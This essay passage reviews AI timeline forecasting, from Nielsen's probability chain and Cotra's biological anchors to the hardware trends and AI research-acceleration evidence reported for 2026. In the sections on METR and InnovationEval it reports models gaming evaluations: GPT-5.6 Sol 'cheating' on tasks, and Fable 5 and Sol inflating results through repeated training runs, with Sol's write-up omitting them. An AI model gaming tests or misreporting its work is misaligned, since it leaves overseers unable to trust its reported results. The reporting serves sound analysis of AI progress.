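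**p(singularity) = p(human-level AI) × p(rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI) × p(transformed world, given self-improvement)**

He asks what probabilities a reasonable person could assign to each step within the next hundred years. He allows anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for human-level AI, because he thinks a more extreme value would require an understanding of intelligence that nobody has. He allows the same range for self-improvement, and 0.2 to 0.9 for the transformation. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.002, or one chance in 500, and multiplying the highest gives 0.73. With more moderate values, he gets about 1 to 50 per cent.

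Nielsen used this calculation mainly to argue that people should not laugh at the singularity, since even a committed sceptic ends up giving it a one in 500 chance. But it also limits how confident an enthusiast can be. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of every step should be only 73 per cent sure of the conclusion.

Predicting a calendar date takes more steps than Nielsen's three. For Yudkowsky's date of 2025 to come true, the estimate of the brain's computing power had to be right, computing power had to keep growing at the same pace, the software had to be ready when the hardware was, the first AIs had to replace a whole industry's engineers, and each later doubling of computing speed had to take no more work than the last. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent.

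One of Nielsen's readers objected that the answer depends on how finely one divides the argument. If someone splits the last step in two and again allows 0.2 to 0.9 for each half, the range for that step falls from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81, even though the step itself is the same. Nielsen replied that the laws of probability guarantee the same result either way. He is right if the probabilities for the two halves are consistent with the original one, but people who give every step a similar probability will make almost any long argument look unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities also works only if every step is necessary. A slow software project would only delay Yudkowsky's singularity, and Vinge's other routes could produce one without these steps.

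### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to repair the brain-based method. Her draft report forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. It differs from the older forecasts mainly in that it gives a probability distribution instead of a year and counts the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run it.

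Training changes the numbers enormously. The method multiplies three quantities:

**training computation = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples**

The middle term is the horizon, which is roughly how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Yudkowsky later quoted figures from the report, including 10^16 operations a second for a network comparable to a brain and 10^13 training examples. With these figures and a horizon of one second, training takes 10^29 operations, or about 300,000 years on a machine just fast enough to run the finished network. The total rises to about 4 × 10^32 operations with a horizon of one hour and about 3 × 10^36 with a horizon of one year.

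Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she treated several as separate "anchors" and weighted them by plausibility. She added other anchors, including the computation that all animal brains performed during evolution. For comparison, OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

She then estimated how fast developers would close the gap. That depends on how much they spend each year, how much computation a dollar buys and how efficiently their algorithms use it. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the report gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

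### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Much of it is an imaginary dialogue in which he tells Moravec in 1988 and Open Philanthropy in 2020 that they are making the same mistake.

His main argument is that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. The first follows a neat curve, but the second is very hard to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and AI arrives when the available computing power meets it. A forecaster therefore cannot date AI from the computing curve alone.

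Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computing power does not show how much AI would need, because brains and machines use computation so differently. He compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use electricity. He thought they would also see the absurdity for computation if they knew how brains and future AIs use it.

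He was also suspicious that a report written in 2020 had put AI in about 2050, because Charles Platt had long ago complained that AI always seemed to be thirty years away. He thought more anchors and wider margins did not help if the method was wrong. He expected researchers to find different and cheaper methods long before anyone paid for the enormous training runs in the report, so he thought its dates were probably too late. He counted his own teenage forecasts among the failed predictions and mentioned that he had once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt.

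### The replies

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had misrepresented Moravec by saying he predicted strong AI for about 2010, when Moravec had given that date only for the hardware. The objection weakens the claim that the method has never worked, because the method's most prominent early failure was not quite a forecast of AI. It doesn't affect the argument about the three quantities.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the biological anchors report explicitly did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out in the method but still found it useful for setting limits on when AI would arrive. He argued that AI should arrive not much later than the date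 when brute-force training becomes affordable, and that a better method could only bring it forward. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew whether brute force would work, and he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

In the highest-rated reply to the essay, Carl Shulman defended paying attention to hardware. He argued that computing power had grown much faster than the number of researchers and probably accounted for more of AI's progress, especially since some better algorithms required better hardware. On this view, forecasters should consider computing power, labour and time together, but give computing power the most weight.

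A rough calculation supports Shulman. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Training GPT-3 took about a tenth of that, and training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the brain's total. Language models became widely useful around when their training passed a human lifetime's worth of computation. The match is loose, because with Carlsmith's full range the lifetime figure could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26. Still, a forecast based only on that threshold would have put major progress in roughly the right decade, which cannot be said of most forecasts in the 2012 database.

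### What happened to 2052

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had decided that automating most AI research would be enough to make AI transformative, even if it could not yet do nearly every job, because the resulting systems could soon do the remaining jobs. She also thought developers could probably use shorter horizons to train AI for that research.

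Readers noticed that Cotra's new figures assigned a chance of nearly 4 per cent to each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1 per cent to each year of the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on AI was rising too fast to last, so the chance might well be highest during the boom. In later predictions for 2026, she gave a 10 per cent chance to the near-full automation of AI research.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, traces the error in the original date mainly to one input. Cotra had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved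 every sixteen months. She assumed a slower rate for general AI because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily. Progress was in fact faster on general AI, where there was more left to improve. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Cotra expected the effective computation for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, doubling every three and a half months instead of every six and a half. Alexander puts the growth needed at about twelve powers of ten, or forty doublings, so an error of three months per doubling adds up to ten years. Forty doublings from 2020 would end around 2042 at the slower rate and around 2032 at the faster one, if the rate stayed constant. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When John Crox put updated figures into Tom Davidson's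 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The main source of error in the 1990s forecasts was the estimate of the brain's computing power. Over forty doublings, the growth rate matters more, and a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by less than two years. This is why Alexander found that removing all the stranger anchors, and keeping only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the result. But the report used a single value for the growth of algorithmic efficiency instead of a range, so its spread of probable dates was too narrow. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date of 2030 or earlier.

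Alexander concluded that the method had worked well apart from one bad number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagreed, arguing that a chain of rough guesses is reliable only if each guess is roughly right. Five independent inputs that are each off by a factor of two typically produce an error of less than a factor of five, but one meaningless input can ruin the whole estimate. Most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, and the critique took that anchor's inclusion as a warning about the reasoning behind the others. It also rejected the defence that absurdly high and absurdly low anchors had cancelled out.

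When Cotra's spreadsheet came out in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. The model could therefore give a much earlier date even then, but its answer depended on who chose the inputs. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield either 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that the intuition came first.

Yudkowsky was right that the report's date was too late, though not clearly for the reason he gave. Researchers did not abandon large neural networks for something cheaper, and the models kept improving well beyond GPT-3. The "reasoning" models that appeared from 2024, which use more computation to work out each answer, support his argument better. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only two or three times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had differed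 by a factor of about a hundred, and attributes much of the recent speed-up to the shift to reasoning models. Alexander considers this shift too small to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had predicted. One commenter added that its benefits are limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

Some later forecasters still use Cotra's measure of effective computation but no longer base the required amount on the brain. The AI Futures Project uses the length of the coding tasks that existing models can complete to estimate how much effective computation a fully automated programmer would need.

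## What computing power and AI had reached by 2026

Forecasters in the 1990s generally extrapolated a single trend, in which computers became faster and cheaper together. After about 2004, individual processors almost stopped getting faster and the price of computing fell more slowly, but the total computing power that companies devoted to AI eventually began doubling in less than a year.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

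Until the mid-2000s, engineers who made transistors smaller could also run them faster without overheating the chip. The heat from each square millimetre is roughly:

**heat ∝ transistors per square millimetre × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

When engineers shrank every length by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each had 1.4 times less capacitance, the charge it needs for each volt. They could also lower the voltage by the same factor, which halved the voltage-squared term in the formula for power, and raise the clock speed by 1.4 times without increasing the heat from that area.

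This stopped working at around one volt, because lowering the voltage further made transistors leak too much current when they were supposed to be off. (Finney had warned the Extropians about silicon's minimum voltage in 1997.) With the voltage fixed, the same step doubles the heat. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and the company's fastest desktop processor twenty years later peaked at 6.2 GHz. If clock speed had doubled every two years, the later processor would have run at nearly 4,000 GHz.

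As transistors shrank, chipmakers fitted more of them on each chip and used the extra ones to add processors. Graphics cards take this furthest, because they work out the colours of millions of pixels at once. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 has 3,584 arithmetic units. Its RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760 and is nine times as fast, mostly because of the additional units.

More units help only if the work splits into pieces that can run at the same time. Neural networks suit this well because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. The researchers who won the 2012 image-recognition contest trained their network on two gaming graphics cards.

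### How fast each quantity doubled

The table gives separate doubling times for quantities that the older forecasts treated as one. The density figures compare an Intel Pentium 4 from 2000 with the chips in the two graphics cards. The figure for training runs compares the 2012 contest winner, which took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train, with GPT-4. The three rows on AI supercomputers and chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports the seven-month figure.

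| What grew | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor | 2004–2024 | less than one doubling in 20 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2000–2017 | 2.3 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2017–2025 | 3.4 years |
| Arithmetic per dollar, Nvidia gaming cards | 2017–2025 | about 4.5 years |
| Fastest scientific supercomputer | 2018–2024 | 20 months |
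| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months |
| AI chip capacity sold each quarter | 2024–2026 | 9 months |
| Total AI chip capacity | 2022–early 2026 | 7 months |
| Largest AI training runs | 2012–2023 | 5 months |

Sales of AI chips grew even faster in 2023, by about sixfold. If sales now keep doubling every nine months, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to the same pace. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

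By January 2026 the world's AI chips matched the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. By that measure the world had enough processing power for at least 15 million brains, so a shortage of it can't explain why no machine had replaced a human researcher.

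### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

The forecasters of the 1990s assumed that computing power would grow because it got cheaper. Roughly 70 per cent of the recent growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers came instead from companies spending more. Epoch AI found that performance doubled every nine months and cost every 13 months, which is 1.33 doublings of performance and 0.92 doublings of cost a year. Computing per dollar therefore improved by the difference, 0.41 doublings a year, and at that rate it doubles every 2.4 years.

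*AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an account of the same study in the newsletter Superintelligence, also reports that the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip must therefore have grown about 1.6-fold a year too, but the cost per chip, including its share of the rest of the machine, rose by nearly a fifth a year.

If computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a buyer gets ten times as much for the same money after five years. If it doubles every 2.4 years, that takes eight years, and at the pace of the gaming cards it takes about fifteen. This slowdown affected any forecast for a machine at a fixed price, such as Kurzweil's $1,000. Forecasts for the largest machines did better because buyers kept paying more for them.

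Budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings. If the cost of the largest machines stopped rising while the price of computing power kept falling as before, their performance would double every 2.4 years instead of every nine months.

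### AI in 2016 and 2020

Goertzel's ten-year programme pointed to 2016, and Eder's window had opened by then. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. *When Is the Singularity?* (Markoff, 2016) described the program as a product of recent advances in pattern recognition, which had also improved speech recognition and computer vision. AlphaGo could only play Go. No program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject or take over an engineer's job. Most AI researchers discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion.

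Markoff also thought that Moore's law was about to stall, and he took this as further evidence against a quick path to thinking machines. Transistor density has grown more slowly since then, so he was nearly right about Moore's law. His inference about AI failed because developers bought more chips and used them in parallel.

Yudkowsky had given 2020 as the date for AI at the ordinary pace of research, and as the end of the range he gave Fehlinger. By then supercomputers had passed 10^17 operations a second, the highest of the main estimates for the brain. The best language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs and short pieces of code but often strayed from the subject or made up facts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, could barely write a coherent paragraph, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. By 2018 some language models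 had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models are among those listed, gives the results for the leading models as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. If the best model in 2022 could complete tasks that take a person 30 seconds only half the time, any forecast of human-level AI by 2020 was wrong by a wide margin.

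The increase from 30 seconds to 12 hours is a factor of 1,440, or 10.5 doublings in about four years. But these are the task lengths at which a model fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes by that standard, but only 27 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate.

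The newest models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours. Buntz (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust.

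### AI in December 2026

In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Armstrong and Sotala had used such a proof as their example of an unpredictable insight, and it came with an AI's help before anyone had built a machine that could do everything a person can.

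An agent is a model that works towards a goal in many steps, running programs and reading the results. In software, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of the three AI research tasks Anthropic gave it, each of which would take an expert more than 40 hours.

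AI also wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic put into production, and the company's leaders estimated the share at over 90 per cent with scripts and experiments included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

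Anthropic said that the eightfold increase in code overstated the gain in productivity, and the median guess among 130 employees was a fourfold gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to argue that eight times the code implied more than twice the output per researcher. Kwa had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and some colleagues disagreed.

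OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents finished tasks from the company's own researchers without help. Between March and October, the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work. For example, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so the rise is not a clean measure of ability.

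OpenAI staff still credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents still could not do the work without a researcher, but by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, far more than most engineers earn.

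### Tests of AI as a researcher

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines. The most direct public test so far is InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe for Epoch AI. They asked whether a model could invent something as useful as a recent human invention it had never seen:

1. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The two models they tested had finished training before they could have read the paper.
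2. They gave each model a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.
3. They asked it to develop a new technique and compared its gain over the baseline with the gain from the human method.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

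Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up did not mention its own. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failures. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble not only coming up with ideas but also carrying out one that someone else had already made work. The test covers only one invention, though, and the models might have done better on another.

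In July another group had tried something similar with whole research papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers for up to six days each. They read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers who had written the human papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents kept following unpromising lines of work, and one declared its project finished seven hours early.

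Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew the questions so well that they may have graded more harshly than ordinary reviewers. But the pattern matches Epoch AI's. The same generation of models did very well on a task with a clear measure of success. Anthropic asks its models to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. An experienced person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold a year later.

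### Whether progress has begun to feed on itself

An AI model that can't replace researchers may still speed up their work. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, but later tools sped them up. METR could no longer run a reliable trial because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but that it was too early to tell whether overall progress was accelerating.

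The newest result is from November, after METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. With a great deal of uncertainty, it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

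METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI is strongest, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't judge most of this for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

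Other figures suggest a smaller change. OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for leading models generally since late 2024. This is weak evidence against a doubling, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index differ.

Some of the acceleration also has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which people invented. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that such models brought large gains mostly without larger training runs. METR also thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

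If the estimates are right, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same speedup would result if AI did 44 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Progress would then stay at that rate until AI took over more kinds of work. In Yudkowsky's series, by contrast, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. METR measured at most one doubling, which is consistent with both a constant speedup and Yudkowsky's series.

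Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast, since a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

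METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further.

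### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts differ nearly as much as those of the 1990s, partly because they still predict different events. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. He had named 2028 as a likely date for well over a decade, and in a 2023 interview he traced the belief to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which based its forecasts on hardware trends.

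Others forecast the automation of AI research. Futunn reports that in May, Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and that it is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, like Yudkowsky's 2010. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing its own threshold for automated AI research by late 2027.

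Some reactions to METR's report went further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Todd, who by then had extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously called it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

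Researchers outside these circles have given much later dates, though for a harder test. A 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 of them gave a combined forecast of a 50 per cent chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The survey also predates most of the progress described above.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, rather than as fast as AI improves. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they think most tests of self-improvement use tasks with checkable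 answers.

The experiments in AI research support them on the second point. Their point about organisations is a strong objection to forecasts of a transformed economy, but a weaker objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies.

### What the curves got right about cause and order

The forecasters who relied on computing trends were right that much more computing power would help produce much more capable AI. Many AI researchers of the time thought they mainly needed better theories. The methods that worked could use enormous amounts of computation, and they fit well with Moravec's expectation that programs would learn from examples on large central computers.

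But the forecasters were wrong about why computing power would grow. They expected it to grow almost automatically as chips became cheaper, but it grew because companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars after earlier, weaker AI had impressed customers and investors. Useful AI therefore came both before and after the largest computers. A price curve can't show this feedback, which depends on whether people will pay for each generation of models.

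The forecasters were right that hardware would come before software, but most of them allowed no time between the two. Supercomputers reached the lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 and the upper one in 2018. AI agents that could finish a day's work arrived in 2026, between eight and 21 years later. Kurzweil had allowed about ten years for this gap, and Moravec's most cautious estimate was about twenty.

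Machines acquired their abilities without assemblers and in a surprising order. Moravec expected robots to repeat the course of evolution, gaining animal-like perception and movement first and human reasoning last. By December 2026 AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but LeCun could still object that it did not drive as generally as a teenager.

The acceleration at Anthropic also differs from the runaway in "Staring into the Singularity", in which AIs first equal human researchers and then design faster chips. At Anthropic, the speed-up began while people were still directing the work, and it came from better training methods rather than faster hardware growth. The situation is closer to the bottleneck before human level that Yudkowsky described in *Singularity Analysis* in 1998. A model that makes training code run 52 times faster, while its successors fail to match one new training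 method, can tune existing work but cannot yet invent much.
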